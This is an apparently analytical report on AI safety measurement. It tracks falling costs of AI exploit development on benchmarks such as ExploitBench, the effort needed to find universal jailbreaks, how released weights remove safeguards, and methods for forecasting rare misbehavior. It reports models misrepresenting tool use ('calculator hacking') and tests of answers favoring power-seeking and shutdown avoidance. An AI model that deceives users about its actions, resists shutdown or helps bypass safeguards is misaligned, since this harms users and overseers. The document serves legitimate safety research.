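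More recent work suggests that the lower end of this range is closer to the truth. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year for models that offered the best value at the time. They multiplied prices by the number of tokens each model used on a whole benchmark, whereas Epoch AI tracked the price per token. The difference is large for reasoning models, which often use many more tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold but a model uses five times as many tokens, the cost of an answer only halves. Gundlach and colleagues also had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data start in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period.

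The rate of decline varies with the level of performance. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. If hacking follows the same pattern, the cost of the newest and most dangerous abilities will fall fastest.

Gundlach and colleagues also separated the effects of technical progress and price competition. They compared all models with open-weight ones, which many companies can host, so competition keeps their prices close to cost. On the science questions, the price fell 5.3-fold a year. Competition accounted for a factor of about 1.15, cheaper hardware for 1.43 and better algorithms for 3.2. On competition mathematics, the price fell 11.7-fold a year, with factors of 2.5 from competition, 1.43 from hardware and 3.3 from algorithms. The price fell about twice as fast in mathematics,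 although the gains from hardware and algorithms were almost the same.

This breakdown does not exactly match the three factors in the formula. A better algorithm may let a developer run a smaller model with the same ability and charge less per token, so technical progress can look like a price cut. List prices reflect all of these causes. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, a roughly fourfold drop each year. That median covers the models on sale at the time, including small and weak ones.

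While old abilities became cheaper, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. A new ability therefore tends to be expensive at first and then become cheap. None of the benchmarks involves hacking. The closest is a set of software engineering tasks, but Gundlach and colleagues have too little data on it to be sure that the cost of doing those tasks fell.

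### ExploitBench and the arrival of Mythos Preview

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Chrome and several other browsers. For each flaw, a model received a short description and the patch that fixed it, and had three attempts of up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. Programs then checked for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to a full exploit that runs the attacker's own code. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of dollars to avoid penalizing expensive models.

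Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, fully exploited 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight public models fully exploited any in the main setup. Mythos Preview was also by far the most expensive, averaging $204 per attempt, compared with $30 for Claude Opus 4.7. Lee and Brumley say on the benchmark's website that the Mythos Preview costs are estimates, not billed prices.

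Mythos Preview's 123 attempts cost about $25,000. It typically succeeded in two out of three attempts on the flaws it fully exploited, which implies about 36 successes at roughly $700 each. Opus 4.7's 123 attempts cost about $3,600 and produced no successes, so by the one-third rule for unsolved tasks, its cost per success was probably at least $1,200.

The costs alone therefore show only that Mythos Preview was probably at least 1.7 times cheaper per success, but the real difference was probably far larger. Opus 4.7 never got past V8's sandbox, the barrier that confines an attack to a small part of memory, while Mythos Preview did so on 21 flaws. Lee and Brumley also found that the public models often stalled with many turns left, and concluded that a larger budget would not have taken them much further.

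Costs could be measured earlier for the easier stages of an attack. Triggering a flaw cost as little as $0.32, and building useful tools inside the sandbox cost as little as $5. Opus 4.7 reached the tool-building stage on 12 flaws. A developer could track the cost of these intermediate stages from one model to the next while full exploits remained out of reach, but a cheap early stage can precede a very hard one, as it did in the sandbox.

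The harness also had a large effect on cost. GPT-5.5 cost about $51 per attempt in the main setup and $10 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. It produced its only full exploit of the study in Codex, in an attempt that cost $17.80. Switching to Codex cut the cost per attempt about as much as a typical year of falling prices does.

### Results since Mythos Preview

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) updated SCONE-bench with 12 attacks that became public after January 1, 2026. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts for $35 million in simulated revenue, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model. Among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, simulated revenue doubled every 0.7 months, compared with every 1.1 months before. The paper did not update the token counts, so the newer results show a large gain in ability but not how cost changed.

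They also report results from ExploitGym, a set of 898 vulnerabilities with a two-hour limit per attempt. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them as intended, about ten times as many as Opus 4.6, which exploited 15. The cost per success would have fallen tenfold only if attempts with the two models cost the same. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview's attempts cost seven times as much as Opus 4.7's. If the same ratio applied between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, the cost per success would have fallen by only about a third.

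Other measures also suggest a jump in ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the earlier trend. AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and it found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend.

Counts of newly discovered flaws are harder to interpret. In May 2026, after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview, serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organizations were 262% above their 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and Epoch AI points out that organizations may have found more flaws because they spent more. Even if the cost of finding each flaw had stayed the same, a budget 3.6 times as large would produce the same rise.

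Stronger models have followed. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 was better at hacking than Opus 4.8 but well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. It later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in December OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that AISI had built.

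### The fall in human labor

The time people spend guiding the model can account for much of the total cost. Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* describes a Chrome exploit that a researcher built with Claude in the spring of 2026. The model used 2.3 billion tokens, which cost $2,283, and the researcher spent about 20 hours getting it out of dead ends. The article puts the total at about $6,283. That values the researcher's time at $200 an hour, so almost two-thirds of the total is labor. Mythos Preview later built V8 exploits with no human help, though on different flaws and under different conditions.

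RAND's comparison of chatbot users with Claude Code is the clearest evidence that hacking with AI now requires less skill. In the first study, people given eight hours and chatbots based on the best models of August 2025 almost never solved the harder challenges. RAND found no statistically significant benefit from the chatbots, even though some participants had a background in cybersecurity.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and solving the whole set cost less than $20. In about eight months, the harder challenges went from nearly impossible to very cheap for an attacker without expertise.

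Better models may account for only part of this change. The people in the first study had to carry out a chatbot's suggestions themselves, whereas Claude Code ran its own commands. To separate the two effects, RAND would have had to also run the 2025 models in Claude Code. RAND also saw one model save time and money by building on progress that another model had made on the same target. Testers who don't reset their targets between attempts will measure costs that are too low.

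### Cheaper models and one vendor's series

In August 2026, XBOW found that mid-priced models such as GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.5 performed strongly at many hacking tasks, Johnson reports. Six months earlier, models in this class often got lost in long tasks, so extra attempts helped little. XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, said that users can now give the cheaper models more time, which sometimes lets them overtake the most advanced ones.

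An ability can become cheap this suddenly because the cost per success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. A low price per attempt doesn't help until the model succeeds at least occasionally. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time costs $20 per success on average, less than a model that costs $30 per attempt and always succeeds.

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports results from late November. Each model attacked the same 100 private test sites without seeing their code. Claude Opus 5 solved 22 sites and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21. The DeepSeek model's predecessor was cheaper to run on Cybench than Claude Opus 4.8. Hy4 Flash had the lowest cost per solved site, at $1.24, but it solved only nine, perhaps the easier ones.

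Organizing the same models differently can also lower the cost of attacks. In an Anthropic experiment that Johnson describes, agents working separately used 6.5 million tokens to find 21 vulnerabilities, or about 310,000 tokens each. Agents that shared information used 27 million tokens to find 266, or about 102,000 each. This threefold reduction is nearly as large as the one measured on SCONE-bench over four generations of Claude.

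The steepest published fall is tenfold in about two months, reported in *The falling cost of a hack* by Xint, a company with a product to sell. The paper tracks the cost of finding a single serious flaw in V8. The best model available at first failed to find it after 25 hours and $350. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and another run in September took 13 minutes and cost $4.24.

One flaw cannot represent hacking in general, and Xint, which sells automated security testing, may have chosen this one because the change was so striking. We also can't tell from the prices of two successful searches how often such searches fail. If only one search in ten succeeded in September, the cost per success would be about $42, almost the same as the July price. Xint also dates the failed search inconsistently, to May in one description and to eight months before the cheapest success in another.

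### Which series kept the tasks and the harness the same

A fall in cost can be credited to better models only if the testers kept the tasks and the harness the same. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on its hardest private tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late fall. The tasks stayed the same, but Irregular changed the harness along the way, and it attributes the rise to both the models and the harness.

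| Series | Same tasks | Same harness | Cost data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, four Claude generations | Same pool, but each model solved its own subset | Yes | Tokens per successful exploit |
| SCONE-bench, 2026 update | Yes, 12 contracts | Apparently | None, only simulated revenue |
| ExploitBench, main setup | Yes | Yes | Dollars per attempt |
| ExploitGym | Yes | No, each developer's own | None, only a time limit |
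| Irregular's private tasks | Yes | No | None |
| RAND's challenges | Yes | No, chatbots and then an agent | Total dollars, for the agent only |
| Xint's V8 flaw | Yes, one flaw | Not stated | Dollars per search |

Only the first SCONE-bench series follows one developer's models over several generations while using a single harness and measuring cost. It ends with Opus 4.5, in late 2025, and nobody appears to have published a continuation. ExploitBench also uses a single harness and measures cost, but Lee and Brumley tested their nine models at about the same time, and only one model produced full exploits in the main setup.

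ExploitBench could become the longer series, because Lee and Brumley have released the software and fixed every component of the test environment to a set date. A developer could run each new model on the same 41 flaws and publish the tokens, price and success rate separately. The main difficulty is that the flaws and descriptions of how to exploit some of them are public, so newer models may have seen more of this material in training. The benchmark changes the memory layout between checks, so a model cannot succeed by copying an old exploit exactly. But the model may still use fewer tokens if it remembers the general method, and costs would then fall faster on these 41 flaws than on new ones.

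## Why can safeguards become harder to bypass while dangerous abilities become cheaper?

An attacker who uses a commercial AI model faces two separate costs. The capability cost is the cost of completing a dangerous task once the safeguards have been bypassed. The safeguard cost is the cost of getting past the refusal training, filters and monitoring. The capability cost tends to fall as models improve, as it has in hacking. The safeguard cost can rise at the same time because it depends mostly on how much work the developer has put into its defenses.

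### AISI's time-to-jailbreak results

AISI measures how hard a model's safeguards are to bypass by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that gets past the safeguards for most harmful requests in a domain. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert bypassed the older model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. Bypassing the newer model's safeguards took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

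Two models are not enough to establish a trend, and AISI does not name them, so they may come from different developers. A ready-made attack happened to work on the older model, so the 10 minutes don't include time to invent one. But testers get faster with practice, which would make the true increase larger than the measured one.

Biological expertise became easier to get from models over roughly the same period. AISI first saw models write feasible laboratory protocols in late 2024. A year later, models could write detailed protocols in seconds, while a human expert needs several hours. On one difficult virology task, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol when they used leading models instead of only the internet. AISI did not calculate a cost per success, but each protocol took less time and skill than before.

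AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The answers it obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so an attacker who puts in the effort to bypass the safeguards gets nearly all of the model's ability.

The time needed to break a model's safeguards varies widely, according to Xander Davies of AISI in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. One model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers have concentrated on biology, and a monitor built for one kind of harm may not catch another. Times also varied among the latest models from different companies, with some taking about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. Open-weight models took about as little time to break as poorly defended closed ones.

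Davies said that some people had expected smarter models to become harder to jailbreak because they would understand the situation better. AISI checked this by comparing many models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks in a public competition run with the company Gray Swan AI. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance. Davies attributes the 40-fold rise to targeted investment by developers, such as separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations. AISI adds that a more capable model may be easier to attack if its developer does not also improve its defenses.

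AISI's published results from 2026 concern hacking. OpenAI reported that in the spring, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. For the capability tests, OpenAI gave AISI a version of the model that refused less. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert-level tasks within five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4, although the margins of error overlap. It also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, which GPT-5.4 had not done.

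OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how AISI tested the next generation over several rounds. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's ability intact. We can't compare these times with the six hours for GPT-5.5, because AISI could now see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and live feedback from the classifiers, none of which real attackers have. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expects more testing to reveal similar ones.

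The effort needed to bypass safeguards also depends on the attackers' tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, bypassing safeguards could take fewer expert hours even if the safeguards were no weaker.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, has estimated safeguard cost in dollars. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models in July on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain.

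The researchers generated 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500. They tried each attack on a few requests, then used the full set of requests only for the attacks that had worked well.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
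|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The dollar figures for Grok and Gemini are a form of cost per success, calculated as the amount spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For the other two models, Timm and colleagues used the same reasoning as the rule for unsolved tasks. If a universal jailbreak exists, finding it this way would probably cost at least $14,000.

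*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) acknowledges that these figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Someone starting from nothing would also have to build or obtain them. But a skilled attacker might pay much less than $14,000, because FAR.AI left out some of the most powerful kinds of attack. FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak, while AISI's experts took six hours to find one, which is $1,200 of labor at $200 an hour.

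The estimated cost also depends on how it is calculated. FAR.AI's announcement gives $24 as the cost of a universal jailbreak for hacking with Grok. A more elaborate estimate in the technical report is $206, because it discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. The four models ranked in the same order under every method the researchers tried.

The results also differ between domains, which the overall figures don't show. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, including Grok. This contradicts the announcement, which describes a $58 attack on Grok that worked in every domain, but it fits Davies's observation that developers have put most of their effort into biology.

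Timm and colleagues judged whether answers were detailed and relevant, but did not check whether they were correct. An easy jailbreak therefore shows that a model will help, but not how useful that help is.

The leaderboard compares developers at one date and does not show a trend over model generations. The researchers tested a few older models, but found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, or the newer Claude and GPT models. This gives only a minimum cost for each model, so we can't tell whether the actual cost rose or fell. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-designed universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to zero, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. Safeguards can therefore improve against one kind of harm and not others, even within a single developer's series.

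### How a combined figure can mislead

A universal jailbreak is mostly a one-time expense, like a harness. If it costs J to find and each success then costs C, n successes cost

J + nC

In this hypothetical example, the developer strengthens its safeguards while the model becomes ten times cheaper to use for attacks:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a universal jailbreak (J) | $10,000 | $40,000 |
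| Each success after that (C) | $1,000 | $100 |
| Total for one success | $11,000 | $40,100 |
| Average over 100 successes | $1,100 | $500 |

A tester who reports only the cost of the first success would conclude that the new model is almost four times as expensive to misuse. But an attacker planning 100 attacks would pay less than half as much per attack with the new model, which becomes cheaper overall at the 34th success.

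This assumes the jailbreak keeps working. If the developer finds and fixes it, or bans the attacker's accounts, the attacker has to spend some or all of J again. Fixing jailbreaks quickly can therefore keep the total cost high even when each one is fairly easy to find.

Safeguards and capabilities have improved together in OpenAI's recent models. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 20 recent V8 flaws, Astra succeeded in running an attacker's code much more often than Sol while using far fewer output tokens. Astra also scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from Sol's 30.3%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

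The share of requests not refused fell 4.8-fold, from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. If attackers repeated their requests until one got through, and paid the full price for each attempt, the capability cost could fall 4.8-fold from Sol to Astra without changing the combined cost per success. Real attackers would probably look for a reliable jailbreak instead, so this only illustrates how much a combined figure could hide.

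OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol more clearly separate the effort needed to bypass safeguards from the effort needed to elicit dangerous abilities. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, Sol succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, Sol's success rate with the jailbreak was 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

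If every attempt costs the same, a drop in the jailbreak's success rate from 83.0% to 10.0% makes each success 8.3 times as expensive. The model's hacking ability was the same throughout, but once the rate reached 0%, a developer that tested only the protected version would see no sign of that ability. The 0% also applies only to this jailbreak, and AISI found others.

### Which cost a capability threshold needs

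A capability threshold has to be based on the capability cost, which is why developers already try to test models without safeguards. If existing safeguards raise the measured cost, a developer may decide that it doesn't need better ones, even though the model's dangerous abilities are growing.

The safeguard cost matters next, when a developer decides whether the protections are strong enough for release. For each kind of harm, the developer could compare this cost with the budget of the attackers it is concerned about. Based on the random-search results, Grok 4.5 would look well defended for biology but badly defended for chemical weapons.

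The two measurements also call for different responses. If the cost of eliciting a dangerous ability falls, that is a reason to start building stronger safeguards for the next model. A fall in the cost of bypassing safeguards is a reason to repair the current model's defenses, and may be due to a new attack tool rather than a change in the model.

Outsiders can estimate the safeguard cost through ordinary paid access, as FAR.AI did. Measuring the capability cost of a closed model usually requires the developer to supply a version that refuses less. Any remaining refusals can distort the measured cost, as they did on Cybench, so testers should count them separately.

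### When model weights are released or stolen

Releasing a model's weights removes most of the difficulty of bypassing its safeguards. The developer's filters and monitoring no longer apply, and the developer can no longer fix a jailbreak or ban an account. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove the trained refusals, which is consistent with the fine-tuning experiments.

If the new model in the earlier example leaks and removing its refusals costs $500, the first success costs $600 instead of $40,100. That is a 67-fold drop, even though the model is no more capable than it was before the leak.

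The capability cost remains, but it may change too. The attacker has to rent or buy hardware, which could make each attempt with a large model more expensive than through the developer's service. But the attacker can also train the model further on the dangerous task, which may raise its success rate.

Whoever obtains stolen weights can use them as if the developer had released them, and theft can happen before the model is on the market, which is one reason to protect a model during development. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that when Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, the company introduced stricter isolation and encrypted the model's checkpoints, the copies of its weights saved during training.

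Unlike refusals and monitors, filtering dangerous material out of the training data is meant to keep the model from learning the ability, so it raises the capability cost and can still offer some protection after release. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering was effective in open-weight protein models but that fine-tuning might undo its effect.

Even if nobody steals a well-defended model, its safeguards restrict access to an ability only until a less protected model catches up. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare. In 2026, it found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the delay had been 6 to 10 months. If the delay stays the same, a hacking ability that first appears behind strong safeguards will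 be available about half a year later in an open-weight model whose safeguards take almost no effort to bypass.

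## Can a behavior too rare to appear in tests be forecast?

A developer might test a model on a few thousand queries before release, and users might then send it billions a day. A behavior that occurs once in a million answers would probably never appear in the test but would appear thousands of times a day in use. More of the same testing can't close this gap, because a tester needs about three million attempts without a failure, by the rule for unsolved tasks, to show that the failure rate is probably below one in a million. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that precisely measuring even a one-in-100,000 failure rate takes prohibitively many answers.

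*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to forecast behaviors too rare to appear in a small test from the results of that test. The method relies on the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query produces the behavior when the model answers it once. An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved, so two queries that failed to produce a harmful answer get the same result, even though one might succeed once in a thousand tries and the other once in a trillion. That difference helps predict what will happen when people send many more queries.

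### Extending the tail

The more queries people send, the more likely it is that one of them is unusually effective. Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, so Q(1,000) is roughly the probability for the most effective query among 1,000. They forecast Q for large n in four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of every query in the test.
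2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, but it has no upper limit, whereas p cannot exceed 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line. One query in n scores above the level we want, so S = 1/n, and the forecast score is ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a. Converting back gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

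The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. (Jones and colleagues print a minus sign before b in the last formula, but the line before it in their derivation gives a plus.)

In practice, the straight line means that the logarithm of Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the most effective query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth most effective has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast continues at that rate:

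| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. Yet among 100,000 users, someone is forecast to send a query that produces the behavior about once in 60 tries. If each try costs c, a success with that query costs only about 60c on average, but an attacker would first have to find the query.

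Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big random samples follow one of three families of curves, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. In the Gumbel family, the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. The theory does not guarantee that elicitation scores belong to this family. Jones and colleagues suggest, by analogy with the scaling laws for training, that they might, and then check the forecasts against data.

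### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the experiments concerned misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. The researchers calculated how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them were to give one specific harmful answer to each query. They then fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and used it to forecast the highest of these probabilities among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, up to 900 times as many.

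They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine its forecast for extreme ones. The table shows the average errors as factors, converted from the powers of ten in the paper.

| Misuse forecast | Typical error, tail method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 50-fold | 240-fold |
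| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The 50-fold error is less alarming because most of these probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Accuracy was also uneven. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten, which implies that the rest missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Underestimates are the worse mistake for a warning system, and the tail method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

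The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 full answers to each query and counted how many contained a key piece of harmful information. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, but they extended to at most 10,000 queries. When no test query elicited the information more than half the time but a later query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

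To study misaligned behavior, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that a business gives the model), generating 100,000 versions. When no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for forecasts using the bell curve.

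None of these experiments came close to the scale of a real deployment. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, about a thousand times further than anything Jones and colleagues checked. They argue that this is only slightly further on a logarithmic plot, but nobody can confirm that the trend continues that far without sending the billion queries.

### When the test misses a kind of query

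The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption fails when attackers adapt to a model's weaknesses or when ordinary users give a better model new kinds of work. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test queries from past usage or a small beta release, but this helps only if people keep using the model in the same way.

A test can also be too small to include a rare but very effective query. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses an approach that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one, while a deployment of 100,000 queries has an 86% chance. If the test misses the approach, its ten highest scores will not reflect it, and the line will pass far below it. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyzes this weakness mathematically. The estimator usually overestimates danger, which is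 the safer error, but missing a kind of failure can offset this and make the forecast too low.

Cost limits the use of this method on agents. Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a fixed sentence in a single step, without generating any answers. No such shortcut exists for a hacking task that takes hundreds of actions. At the $3.81 per attempt that Irregular paid for its encryption challenge, trying each of 1,000 prompts 100 times would cost $381,000.

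The models in the misuse experiments, except the base models, had learned to refuse, so a developer who wanted to forecast capability alone would have to repeat the procedure on a version that does not refuse.

### Comparing the curves of successive models

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from few queries to many for a single model, which is different from extrapolating from one model generation to the next. Still, a developer could fit a line for each new model using the same queries and the same definition of the behavior, then track how many queries it takes before one of them reaches a chosen elicitation probability. In this hypothetical example, the chosen level is 1%:

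| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 100 queries | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Highest among 1,000 queries | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| Queries needed to reach 1% (forecast) | 51,000 | 6,200 |

The number of queries has fallen about eightfold, and a developer could see this before either model misbehaved in ordinary testing, which would make it a promising early warning. But the forecasts of how common such queries are were typically off by a factor of six, so an eightfold change is barely larger than the error for a single model. Using the same queries for both models should cancel some of the error. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets would also help, since it reduced the typical error to a factor of about 2.4.

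Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for successive models in one developer's series. Jones and colleagues did compare forecast curves for two models that wrote attack queries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better queries than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but each one cost 10 to 100 times as much in the experiment. The researchers used the forecasts to choose which model would do better on a fixed budget. These choices were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the true results differed by more than a hundredfold. Differences between neighboring model generations may often be smaller than that.

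*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing tails across tested models. It tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on prompts from the same precisely defined distribution. Its method estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If a tenth of prompts produce a long answer, a tenth of those produce a very long one, and a tenth of those an extreme one, the extreme answer has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations.

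The measured behaviors, excessively long answers and endless repetition, waste money but are not dangerous. The twelve models also come from many developers, so they do not form a series. The estimates varied substantially with both the model and the prompt distribution. A developer comparing generations would therefore have to use the same distribution for each one, and should probably repeat the comparison with several distributions to see whether the trend holds.

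### Estimating a small probability with fewer attempts

Other researchers have tried to measure rare behaviors directly instead of extrapolating to them. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a narrow case, in which the rare event is the model ranking a particular single token as the most likely next one. Importance sampling performed best in their tests. It draws samples from a process in which the event is common, then gives each sample less weight to correct for the inflated frequency.

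Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a full harmful answer. They made a less safe version of the model, sampled from that, and weighted the results. If the less safe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a harmful answer. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

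Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, plain sampling would have a 95% chance of producing no harmful answer in 500 attempts. A tester could then conclude only that the rate was probably below 0.6%, 60 times the true rate.

Logit path extrapolation, a more recent technique, also uses a less safe version of the model but blends it with the original in varying proportions. Testers measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, starting where compliance is common, and extend the trend to the unblended original. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, plain sampling needed up to 30 times as many attempts to be as accurate at identifying requests that the model would occasionally comply with. The trend is an empirical pattern that may not hold for other models. The technique could also miss failures that take a form in the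 original model that never appears in the less safe version.

These techniques could replace the minimum elicitation cost for an unsolved task with an estimate, at least when the model fails because it refuses. They help much less when the model lacks the ability, because removing its caution does not teach it to hack. A tester would need a more capable version of the model to estimate a tiny probability of success at a task that is too hard for it, and the next model generation usually does not exist yet.

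### OpenAI's forecasts over several releases

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior for four of its models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's latest reply and had the new model write its own. A grader model then counted misbehavior in 20 categories, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers repeated the count on real conversations with the new model. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations.

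OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold in the simulation's predicted rates. For categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. On the subset that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests.

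For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Many rates had barely changed, and the simulation added errors of its own. Its worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which better engineering might fix.

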